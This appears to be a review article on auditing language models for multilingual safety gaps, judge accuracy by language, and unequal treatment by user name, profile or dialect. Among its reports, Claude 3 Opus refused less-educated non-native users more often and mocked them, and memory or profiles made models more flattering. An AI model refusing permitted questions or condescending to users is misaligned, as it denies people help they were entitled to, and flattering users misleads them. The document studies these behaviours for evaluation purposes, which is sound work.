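Labels and careful translations reduce these problems but don't show how much of a gap is due to each. Zhang and colleagues estimate this with item response theory, which exam boards use to work out from a table of right and wrong answers how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. Here the candidates are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as right. The chance of a safe answer is

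$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The other symbols have these meanings:

- **θ (theta):** how safe the language model is in general.
- **δ (delta):** how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English.
- **β (beta):** how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
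- **γ (gamma):** how much harder the language makes every request, for every model.
- **τ (tau):** how much harder this one request is in this one language, beyond everything above. This is the differential item functioning that Dhar and colleagues measured in knowledge tests.
- **α (alpha):** how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For a request with α = 1 and β = 0.5 and a model with θ = 2, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language where δ = 0, γ = 0.3 and τ = 1, it is σ(0.2), or 55%.

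The language as a whole accounts for only about 5 points of the 27-point drop, because without τ the chance would be σ(1.2), or 77%. The other 22 points are specific to this request, so a checker should look at its translation before attributing them to the model's training in that language. For a much safer model with θ = 5, the same request would lower the chance from 99% to 96%. A badly translated request that would be obvious in the scores of less safe models can therefore be hard to notice in those of very safe ones.

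The answers alone can't separate γ from τ. If every request is harder in Swahili by the same amount, a large γ with every τ at zero fits the answers as well as a zero γ with every τ large. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchors, requests that they assume change very little between languages apart from γ. They excluded requests that models nearly always or almost never handled safely, measured how much each remaining request changed between English and the other languages, and kept the 40 that changed least. The calculation holds τ close to zero for the anchors. For other requests, it also pulls τ towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

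Even with anchors, adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ changes none of the predictions, so we can't tell from the data whether Swahili is a hard language or all the models are weak in it. The distinction makes no difference to a Swahili speaker, but it makes γ hard to interpret on its own.

### What 1.9 million answers showed

The study used MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages. It tested 16 models from five companies at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, which produced about 1.9 million answers.

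Each request should be repeated because a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time. In a simulation where a single underlying trait determined safety, that trait explained 24% of the variation in scores when each request had one answer, 73% with ten answers, and over 85% with thirty. Ten answers per request was a compromise between reliability and cost. Models' answers also varied more in low-resource languages, so scores based on one answer per request are least reliable in the languages where testing is most needed.

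English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's. Grok's unsafe answer rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Counting only one setting per model is fairer, because different settings of the same model behave much alike, and on that count English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. Zhang and colleagues also ran a sample of the XSafety benchmark, with one answer per request, and found that 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. These included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than in the first test. It therefore seems well established that some models are least safe in English, but whether a particular model is one of them can depend on the benchmark.

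Translation quality explained only about 1% of the differences in τ, more likely because most of the translations were good than because quality was measured poorly. Bad translations could affect only a few requests, but the average τ for those requests was 0.58, compared with 0.13 for well translated ones. The automatic measures of quality behind the 1% figure did agree poorly with native speakers, which would make any link look weaker than it is, but the native speakers' own ratings showed even less of a link. Checking translations is still worthwhile, particularly in a new test set, where more of them may be bad.

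The researchers also looked at 30 requests with perfect translations and extreme values of τ, and native speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. This count would be more informative if compared with the same count for ordinary requests.

Large values of τ were most common for concrete harms such as theft and weapons. The result for theft depends heavily on the hot-wiring question, which supplies seven of the 15 largest values. Theft has the highest average of any category among the 100 largest values, at 4.0, but without those seven it would be about 2.1, close to the lowest. One faulty question can therefore look like a weakness across a whole category of harm.

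### How far to trust the estimates

The choice of anchors is the weakest part of the method. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which they knew which requests had shifted between languages. When half the requests had shifted, about equally often in each direction, only 4% of the chosen anchors were requests that had shifted. When half had shifted and all of those had become harder, the figure was 60%, which is worse than picking at random. It was 27% in a simulation with shifts like those in the real data, but they had estimated those shifts using the same anchors, so this result is only a check of consistency.

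Half is a realistic share, given that Dhar and colleagues found shifts in 48% of their maths problems. If translation mostly makes requests harder in a particular language, the estimates for that language could be badly wrong. A checker can reduce the risk by having native speakers approve every anchor and by repeating the calculation with a different set of anchors. The list of worst requests also depends on the reference language. When another language replaced English as the reference, typically only about 55 of the 100 largest values of τ stayed on the list, but the number of configurations that were least safe in English stayed between 19 and 22.

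The formula also gives each request the same α in every language. This assumption fails for knowledge tests. Dhar and colleagues found that a question's difficulty in one language predicts its difficulty in another fairly well (an average correlation of about 0.5), but its α in one language barely predicts its α in another (about 0.1). Suppose α falls from 1 to 0.5 in translation and nothing else changes. The safe model from the example above drops from 82% to 68%, while a model with θ = −1 rises from 18% to 32%. Under the formula, these changes would be misread as the request becoming harder for the first model and easier for the second. Nobody knows whether α is as unstable for harmful requests, but fitting it separately in the two languages with the most data would be an easy way to test this.

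The native-speaker checks covered three of the nine translated languages and left out Swahili and Javanese, the two with the least text. Both benchmarks consist of translated requests, and a language model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 as mostly harmless. One of those 45 asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing that request is a mistake, but this scoring counts it as safe. Most of the tested models were also small and are now out of date.

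The formula can predict answers that weren't used to fit it. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, it ranked the safe one higher 94% of the time, compared with 90% for a simple table of each request's average in each language. When a whole language was left out of the data, the formula scored 87.5% and the best simple alternative 70%. However, the alternatives didn't include the obvious one, each request's average across the other languages. For a small test in two languages, a checker could reasonably start with each request's average in each language and inspect the requests where the two differ most.

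### How judges' accuracy varies by language

These numbers all depend on the judge, and judges are worse in some languages than in others. Vij and colleagues report that in the joint test, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. Japanese has plenty of text, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the differences. The institutes divided the languages among themselves, and some may have been stricter than others. The most common cause of disagreement was replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The judge often marked these replies as acceptable.

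Judging is even harder when models act as agents that carry out tasks in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a follow-up joint test, found that disagreement with humans ranged from 15% to 36% across languages for one model and from 23% to 41% for another.

Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers in six African languages. GPT-4.1, their judge, matched the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, which has its own script. Newer judges did little better: Gemini 3.5 reached 63% in Amharic and Claude Opus 5 reached 60%, and both did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. (With three labels to choose from, agreement is naturally lower than with two.)

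The native speakers marked 33% of these answers as unsafe, while the judge marked 18% as unsafe across the full set of requests for the same models and languages. If the sample is representative, as *TukaBench* describes it, the true unsafe answer rates in African languages are nearly twice the published ones. Opus 4.8's apparent advantage outside English could then disappear. However, the judge may have missed unsafe answers in English too, where no native speakers checked its ratings.

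A model's general ability in a language poorly predicts how well it judges answers in that language. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges on requests written directly in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in Korean but ranked seventh in Japanese. Tiny Aya scored highest on a test of general knowledge in Korean but was the worst judge of safety in Korean.

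The judges also kept applying their own definition of unsafe when the instructions gave a different one, as a checker's instructions might for a country with other laws or customs. Under one changed definition, average accuracy on requests fell from 67% to 58%. Accuracy recovered when the researchers removed any mention of safety and asked the judge to sort requests into category 1 or 2. But this change gave almost no benefit when judges scored whole conversations, and under another definition it made them much worse. A checker who needs a local definition therefore has to test whether the judge follows it.

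### Validating a judge in each language

Researchers often use model judges to score answers in languages where they haven't checked the judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. Eight never compared the judge with any reference, and some others did so only in English. Nearly half of the 33 used judges from a single model family.

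The first step is to have at least two native speakers of each language, including English, read a sample of answers in the original and label them without seeing the judge's labels. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers checked 30 answers per language, with native speakers' help in three languages and Google Translate in the others. Agreement with the judge was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, all read through Google Translate, and clearly lower in Chinese and Bengali. With so few answers, this difference may be chance, but translation can also hide the details that a native speaker would object to.

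Because unsafe answers are rare, it helps to draw half the sample from answers the judge labelled unsafe and half from those it labelled safe. Any rate calculated from the sample then needs to weight each half by its actual share of all answers.

Plain agreement is a misleading measure. Suppose the human and the judge each call 5 of 100 answers unsafe but have only one of them in common. They agree on 92 answers, yet the judge has missed four of the five that matter. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

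$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. $p_e$ is 0.905, so κ is only 0.16. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa doesn't show which way the errors go, so a checker also needs two error figures for each language: the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, $s$, and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, $f$. Suppose the true unsafe answer rate is 10% in both English and Amharic, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each. If it catches 95% of unsafe answers in English and 60% in Amharic, it will report 10.4% and 6.9%. The model would look safer in Amharic purely because the judge is worse at it. If $r$ is the rate that the judge reports, the corrected rate is

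$$\frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

which gives 10% in both languages. The correction is only as good as the estimates of $s$ and $f$, so a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

The next step is to score the same answers with a second judge from another company. On the Llama answers to MultiJail, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 305 and 307 English answers as safe, but 88 and 111 Swahili ones. They marked nearly the same number of Swahili answers as unsafe, so they differed mostly over which of the others were valid. These are only totals, and the judges may have disagreed on many more individual answers. Zhang and colleagues compared three judges on 9,450 answers and found a kappa of 0.66 in Javanese and 0.80 in Korean. One of those judges, GPT-5.2, gave GPT-4o mini a lower unsafe answer rate than the other two did, which may mean that GPT-5.2 is lenient towards its own family.

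Two judges can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them can't replace the native speakers. Comparing judges is mainly useful for finding doubtful answers for people to read. In Amharic, judges from three companies each matched the native speakers only about 60% of the time. In a language like this, the checker should have people label enough answers to measure the gap without the judge.

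A judge can also be reliable for one model and poor for another in the same language. In Yoruba, GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers on 78% of GPT-5.2's answers but on only 48% of Grok 3's. The judge therefore needs checking again when the tested model changes, even if the language and the requests stay the same.

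## Repeating the same request with a different user attached

A checker can send a model the same request as if it came from two different users and compare the answers. Keeping both requests in one language avoids translation problems and lets a single judge score every answer.

OpenAI set the pattern for these paired tests with a study of its own chatbot. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, took 1.1 million requests that people had typed into ChatGPT and had models answer them under names that suggest a woman or a man, or an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White user. "First-person" means fairness to the person typing, as opposed to fairness to the people a model ranks when, say, it screens job applications. With some refinements from later studies, the procedure goes like this:

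1. Draw a random sample of real requests and sort them by task.
2. Attach a name, a profile or a memory to each request, in the place where the product itself would store it. Make one version per group, with several names or profiles for each group.
3. Collect several answers to each version, and rerun some requests with nothing changed.
4. Show a judge the two answers without revealing which user got which.
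5. Show them again in the opposite order and average the two verdicts.
6. Subtract one group's result from the other's, average over all requests, and check that the gap is larger than unchanged reruns would produce.

A judge can score refusals and factual errors one answer at a time, so the order of the answers matters only when the judge compares two side by side.

### Choosing the requests and attaching the user

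OpenAI used only the first message of each conversation, since a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message. A model sorted the requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. These tasks covered only about 30% of requests, but sorting is useful because a gap confined to one task can almost disappear in an average across all requests.

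Requests don't belong in the sample if a good answer depends on the user's group. For example, a good answer to a question about abdominal pain may differ between men and women, so a gap there wouldn't be a sign of unfair treatment. Tonneau and colleagues therefore kept to health questions whose answer shouldn't depend on race or sex. They also wrote salary questions that included every detail that could justify a different figure.

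Other requests hide differences between groups because they give the model an answer to copy. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate the pain of invented patients and choose a painkiller, varying only the patient's race and sex. Their pilot included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so Young and Matthews removed it before the main test.

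The place where the name goes affects the result too. OpenAI tried both ChatGPT's memory and the custom instructions in which users can describe themselves. With GPT-4o mini, the same tasks came out as the most stereotyped either way (a correlation of 0.94), but the rates were about twice as high with the name in memory. One likely reason is the message that accompanies custom instructions, which tells the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. Outsiders can copy this message because OpenAI published it, but they can't fully reproduce the memory feature. Their tests may therefore underestimate the effect on users whose names ChatGPT has stored. (At the time of the study, it had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats.)

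An invented chat history takes more work because it has to look real. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests whether a user's biased remarks in an earlier conversation make a model's later answers too agreeable. The researchers generated the earlier conversations with a language model, then asked people how plausible the conversations were and whether the typos, brevity and rhythm resembled a real person's writing.

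### Why a single pair proves nothing

OpenAI examined a public request for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested teaching projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix depended on the user's name. A single pair of responses can't establish a stereotype, because a woman might get a teaching project and a man an engineering one on the first attempt and the reverse on the next. The difference between names also depended on the wording of the request, and it disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

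Suppose a model refuses a certain request 20% of the time, whoever asks. If we send the request once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B, the two results will differ 32% of the time. In half of those cases, or 16% of all tests, the model will refuse the user from group A and answer the user from group B. Anyone who tries enough requests will find a few such pairs, and screenshots of them can look like evidence of bias.

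New requests improve an estimate of the average gap between groups more than repeats of old ones do. OpenAI sampled only two answers per group, each under a different name. Repeats are useful for studying a particular request and for measuring how much the model's answers to it vary.

Young and Matthews measured this instability directly. When they ran the same prompt twice through Ministral 3, a small open model, its decision about strong opioids changed in 17.1% of cases. The two runs differed only in the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. When the patient's stated race or sex also changed, the decision changed in 18.8% of cases. An auditor who reported only the 18.8% would appear to have found serious bias.

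Using the same seed for both patients cut the figure to 7.6%, because much of the randomness was then shared. The 17.1% comes from runs with different seeds, so the two figures don't show that changing the patient makes a model more stable. For half of the 22 set-ups that accepted a seed, using the same one brought no benefit.

### The stereotype score

OpenAI's score removes the effect of chance by subtraction. For each pair of answers, the judge decides whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first to a woman and the second to a man, whether the opposite assignment would be one, or neither. The score compares these verdicts with who actually got which answer:

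$$\text{net stereotype rate} = P(\text{harmful pair}) - P(\text{reversed pair})$$

Suppose ChatGPT suggests teaching and engineering projects equally often, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman gets a teaching project and the man gets an engineering project, which the judge may call harmful. In another 25%, the suggestions are reversed. The score is 25% − 25% = 0, which is correct because the name had no effect.

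Now suppose the model suggests teaching projects to 70% of women and 40% of men. The harmful pairs make up 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% and the reversed ones 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so the score is 30%, the same as the difference between 70% and 40%. When there are only two kinds of answer, the score equals the paired gap. Unlike the gap, it also works for stories and advice, where nobody can list the possible answers beforehand.

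The score misses differences that fit no stereotype. If women got slightly worse recipes than men, the judge would probably answer "neither" and the score would stay at zero. Opposite stereotypes on different requests would also cancel out in the average, although OpenAI rarely saw requests with a negative score.

Hiding the groups from the judge was essential. When the researchers first told it which answer went to the woman, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the labels, which contradicted its first verdict. With the groups hidden, the judge has to work out which answer would stereotypically go to which group, and trivial differences no longer count as harmful stereotypes. The researchers also filtered out the few requests and answers that revealed the user's gender or race.

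Hiding labels matters less for some questions. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a model had acted on a user's stored preference. When the researchers removed the labels showing which answer was written with access to the memory and shuffled the order, 95% of 200 verdicts stayed the same, and the rest changed equally often in each direction. But a checker can't know beforehand whether labels will affect the verdicts, and hiding them takes almost no effort.

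### What OpenAI found

The study tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all of them now old. For gender, the net stereotype rate on random chats was below 0.1% for all models except perhaps GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which the paper is inconsistent. By task, the rate averaged less than 1% for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which exceeded 2% when writing stories. Open-ended tasks like story writing had the highest rates, probably because the model has more choices. Rates were generally lower for race than for gender. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name.

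These rates are low, but they don't seem to be pure chance. Across GPT-4o mini's 66 tasks, reversed pairs were about a tenth as common as harmful ones. If names had no effect, the two would have been equally common.

GPT-4o also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. It found no significant gap for gender or race in random chats drawn from a sample of 100,000. This is evidence against large differences in quality. But real requests have no answer key, so a judge can easily miss errors it would make itself.

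A finding of no gap is more convincing if the same test can find one where it exists. OpenAI provided such a check by testing versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. On tasks chosen because they showed bias, these versions had roughly 3 to 12 times as much gender stereotyping as the finished models. Asked "What is 44:4", the early GPT-4o mini told Melissa that it was a ratio of adults to infants and told Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. (This is only one pair, of course.)

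The stereotype rates depend on a judge, so the researchers had people rate a sample of the same pairs without knowing which user got which answer. They also tried judges from other companies. The table shows the correlation between each judge's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
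| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o agrees well with people on gender but poorly on the Hispanic–White comparison, where it can easily miss real stereotypes. A low rate for Hispanic users is therefore much weaker evidence of equal treatment than a low rate for women. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. This is true for most of the table, but Llama's 0.69 for the Hispanic–White comparison is twice GPT-4o's figure. The samples were small (50 pairs for gender), so some of that difference may be due to chance. Still, a checker could reasonably choose a different judge for each comparison.

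### Listing differences that nobody thought to look for

Stereotype scores and quality ratings measure only the differences that evaluators chose in advance, so OpenAI also had GPT-4o compile its own list of differences in four steps.

The judge began by reading seven requests at a time, with the two groups' answers labelled "Model A" and "Model B". It described any recurring difference in at most six words, which kept the list general and avoided exposing private details. After many such rounds, it merged duplicates and turned each idea into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?" It then answered every question for every pair of answers. A statistical test kept only the differences too consistent to be chance, allowing for the number of questions asked. The researchers could then consider which of the remaining differences might be harmful.

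Across 100,000 chats, GPT-4o picked the answer given to the woman as the one in simpler language 52.1% of the time, with ties split evenly. The answers given to men more often included extra context (51.4%) and specific examples (51.3%). In stories, GPT-4o picked the woman's answer as the one that more often used female pronouns for the main character 52.7% of the time. These differences are too small to notice in a single chat, but together they suggest that women got slightly simpler and less detailed answers, which the quality ratings had not shown.

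However, the judge's assessments of simplicity correlated only 0.48 with people's. In one example, it rated one of two grammar corrections as definitely using simpler language, while people leaned slightly towards the other. The list is therefore best treated as a set of leads. A checker who finds "includes more context" on it could count how many answers to each group leave out a critical fact.

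### When the user states who they are

A biography can reveal much more about a user than a name. In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues added user biographies to questions from the public test sets TruthfulQA and SciQ. Claude 3 Opus refused roughly three times as often when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker as when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused such users 0.03% of the time and Llama 3 refused them 1.83% of the time, both slightly less often than with no biography. The extra refusals were therefore a fault of Claude 3 Opus, not of language models in general.

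The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. Some imitated broken English, and in one, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed to be outside their experience in a small village. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude avoided topics such as nuclear power, female health and the September 11 attacks, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

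Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unusual and that their biographies, mostly written by a language model, are caricatures that may exaggerate the results. Few people describe their background at length before asking a science question. Comparing answers with and without a biography also mixes the effect of having any biography with the effect of its content. The biography of a highly educated native speaker is a better control.

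Newer tests with plainer profiles give mixed results. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The user was always a male sales executive, and only his stated race or nationality changed, so the profile left little to caricature. Stating that he was Black raised the refusal rate. The requests asked for a one-sentence response to the opening of a text about gender, race, religion or politics, topics where mentioning race is perhaps most likely to make a model cautious.

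Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, sent 30 career questions to an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 70B under eight identities that varied in age, gender and whether the user was an immigrant. Neither model refused anybody, but the paper reports differences in tone. The clearest was that GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older women born in the US, using about one more word such as "might" in every two or three answers.

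The evidence for these differences in tone is weak. Each model answered each version only once, and the researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each of the two models, for a total of 224 comparisons. About 11 of these would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers highlight three, do not correct for the number of tests, and describe their results as exploratory. The absence of refusals is more solid, but it shows little about fairness, because modern models rarely refuse career questions from anyone. A checker looking for a gap in refusals needs harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which models do sometimes refuse.

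### Newer models and the pain test

The pain study by Young and Matthews is the most careful of these audits and includes models released as late as October 2026. It varies the patient in a medical case rather than the user who types the request, so it can't show how models treat their own users. But the same design could be applied directly to users.

The researchers tested 17 models in 24 set-ups, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They compared the models' responses for each patient with those for a White man with the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Six differences were significant under a weaker correction, within a single set-up, and in all six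 the Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioids. If any racial gap exists in these ratings, it is very small and doesn't resemble the known undertreatment of Black patients by human doctors.

The results for opioids are less certain. On the clinician's cases, the data could not rule out gaps of up to about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. Nine of the 17 set-ups tested on these cases offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often. An earlier study using the same cases found racial and gender differences with the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

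Changing a model's settings affected its answers more than changing the patient did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often with step-by-step reasoning switched on. A checker therefore has to test the settings that users get, since a result with reasoning off may not hold with it on. This testing is affordable, as the commercial providers charged less than $15 for all the answers in the study.

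### Profiles, memory and flattery

Stored information can also make a model more agreeable, whichever group the user belongs to. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated user profiles covering age, gender, schooling, personality and other traits. A judge compared answers written with and without a profile and chose, for example, the more validating one. If profiles made no difference, the judge would choose the answer written with a profile 50% of the time.

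For personal advice, the judge found the answer with a profile more validating of the user's feelings 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time. With a profile, the models were gentler but also more willing to challenge the user. In debates, after the user agreed or disagreed with a model's argument, the answer with a profile was more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time. A test that measured only warmth, or used only one kind of conversation, would have missed some of these differences.

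Kelley and Riedl also tested whether any extra text would change a model's answers, a control that other paired tests should copy. They gave one model, Qwen3 235B, neutral text in place of a profile and found no effect. Basic demographic facts alone made the model more open to the user's opinion in 74% of comparisons when the user agreed with it and 84% when the user disagreed. The effect therefore came from the personal content rather than the length of the prompt.

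This study compares answers given with and without a user profile, so it doesn't measure a gap between groups. But its results suggest how a gap could arise without any prejudice about the groups. For instance, if younger users tell a chatbot more about themselves, its memory will contain more about them, and they will get more agreeable answers.

Memory can also shift the judgement of a more recent model. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), GPT-5.6 compared a weaker poem by the user with a better one. It preferred the user's poem 65% of the time with an empty memory and 93% of the time when the memory held notes about empathy from earlier sessions. The notes are harmless in themselves, and a user would have no reason to suspect them. A checker has to run the test with an empty memory too, because otherwise the whole 93% would look like an effect of the notes.

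### What names and profiles can't show

A name may suggest a social class, an age and a religion as well as a race, so a difference in how a model responds to Greg and Jamal isn't necessarily about race. Results can also depend on which name is chosen to represent a group. In the pain study, the reference patients were two White men called Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Gemma 3 rated the pain of the other patients 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a small bias against White men.

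Models often don't draw the conclusion that the checker intends, either. Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race from the same prompts they had used in their tests. It identified Black users from their names only 9–36% of the time, depending on the list of names, compared with 99% when a memory note stated the race. For the same job, it suggested salaries about $1,200 higher for users it guessed to be Black than for those it guessed to be White, after allowing for the race that the prompt was meant to signal. The signalled race itself made no clear difference. (A guess made on request may differ from whatever the model infers while giving advice.)

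Asking the model in a separate conversation to guess a user's group from their name takes little effort and helps to explain a finding of no gap. If the model can't tell the groups apart by name, the result doesn't show how it would treat a user whose race it knew. It is also important to use more than one kind of signal for a user's group. Tonneau and colleagues treated the direction that most signals agreed on as correct, and found that a test with a single kind of signal got the direction of the gap wrong 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

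The last weakness is that a paired test can't detect gaps that come from what different groups ask or how they write, because it sends the same request for everybody. Suppose a model has a paired gap of 5 percentage points on medical questions and none on anything else. If medical questions make up 4% of the sample, the average gap is 0.2 points. For a group that asks medical questions 40% of the time, it would be 2 points. A checker who knows what each group asks about can correct for this by weighting the tasks to match.

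Writing style is harder to account for. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not capture it, and all their requests were in English. Changing the name would not reveal the gap in answer quality that Zhou and colleagues found between less and more fluent English. Putting a Vietnamese name on a native English speaker's request shows how the model treats the name, but many people with that name would have worded the request differently.

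## Testing dialects and non-native writing

A checker can change the name in a memory note without touching the request, but a dialect is part of the request itself. To make a user sound Nigerian, the checker has to reword what the user asks, and this can also change the request's length, detail or meaning. If the model then answers worse, any of these changes could be the reason. The same problem arises with people who write English as a second language. (A biography stating that the user's English is poor avoids the rewording, but it tests how the model reacts to the statement and not how it copes with the writing.)

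The usual solution is to write matched versions of a prompt, which ask for the same thing in different kinds of English. A difference between the answers is a paired gap only if the versions match.

### Three ways to make matched versions

The most natural dialect comes from people who speak it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, which paid online workers had rewritten in standard English. The original tweets contain slang and a tone that are hard to imitate. But tweets aren't requests to a model, and the workers may have misread some of them or tidied them up, and tidying would make the standard versions better in ways unrelated to dialect.

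Software can also convert standard English into a dialect by applying grammatical features that linguists have documented for it. One such program, Multi-VALUE, covers 50 varieties of English, according to *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026). In *Lost in the Request* (2026), Chen, Dutt and colleagues used it to test email assistants. They hid names, addresses and times from the program and restored them afterwards, so the conversion didn't alter them. The converted text is unrealistic because the program applied dialect features wherever it could, and few people write like that. Chen and colleagues call the result a deliberate worst case.

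The third option is to have a language model do the rewriting, which is cheap and allows many levels of fluency. For FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 variants of real writing requests, Zhou and colleagues had a model translate Chinese requests into English. They set a level from 1 to 4 for each of five features: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). But the model changed more than they asked it to. For example, requests with richer vocabulary also had more detected spelling errors. At the lowest content level, they asked the model for vague or off-topic ideas, which changes the request as well as its English.

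A reasonable plan is to collect a few hundred real requests from speakers of the dialect, have other speakers write the standard versions, and use software only to extend the test to more requests. For many dialects, the checker will have to build the test from scratch. *DiaLLM* (2026) notes that most research has been on African American English and on mixing languages, and much less on Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

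### Checking that the meaning is the same

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, give an example in which a user asks for advice about buying theatre tickets. One sentence has these two versions:

- **African American English:** "My boss says the budget been canceled this month."
- **Standard English:** "My boss says the budget has been canceled this month."

A check that the two match could go like this:

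1. A script confirms that names, numbers and dates are the same in both.
2. A speaker of the dialect, who hasn't seen the standard version, explains what the first version means.
3. Someone else compares this explanation with the standard version.
4. The checker confirms that one answer key fits both requests.

The second step needs a speaker of the dialect because a stressed "been" in African American English can mean that something happened long ago. The words "this month" rule out that reading here. Without them, the two versions could mean different things, and someone who doesn't know the dialect would probably miss the difference.

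Chen and colleagues also required each dialect version to contain at least two documented features of the dialect. This sentence has only one, but the full request has three, so it would pass.

Automatic checks of meaning are less reliable. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a model to score how similar two texts are in meaning. Tweets in African American English and their standard versions scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But translations of the standard versions into other languages scored only 0.53 to 0.87, while copies with 5% of their letters replaced at random scored 0.96. The score evidently depends on wording as well as meaning, so it is useful for catching gross errors but not for confirming that two texts mean the same thing.

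### How much accuracy dialect costs

Yang gave eight models 1,200 reasoning problems in standard and African American English. All eight did worse in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points, whether or not they reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1% to 88.0% and a small Llama 3 model from 55.9% to 50.2%.

Whether GPT-5.5 or Llama treats dialect speakers worse depends on the measure. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) divides each model's score in dialect by its score in the standard language. The result is 0.97 for GPT-5.5 and 0.90 for Llama, so GPT-5.5 looks fairer. But GPT-5.5's error rate is 8.9% in the standard language and 12.0% in dialect, an increase of about a third, while Llama's increases by only about an eighth. For a model that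 is nearly always right, the increase in errors is more informative than the ratio of scores.

The gap is too consistent to be due to chance, but imperfect matching might explain part of it. Yang ran the similarity check on two other collections but not on these reasoning problems. Some problems also originally contained errors, which Yang corrected where possible. A few altered problems could account for a good part of a three-point gap, so it would be worth having speakers reread the problems that models got right only in standard English.

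Chen and colleagues found a gap of similar size when GPT-5.6-terra answered 400 questions about a user's email. It got 92.8% right with the original wording. Converting that wording into Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian or Black South African English lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points. Adding mistakes typical of learners, such as missing articles, lowered it by 1.8 points, too small a drop to distinguish from chance.

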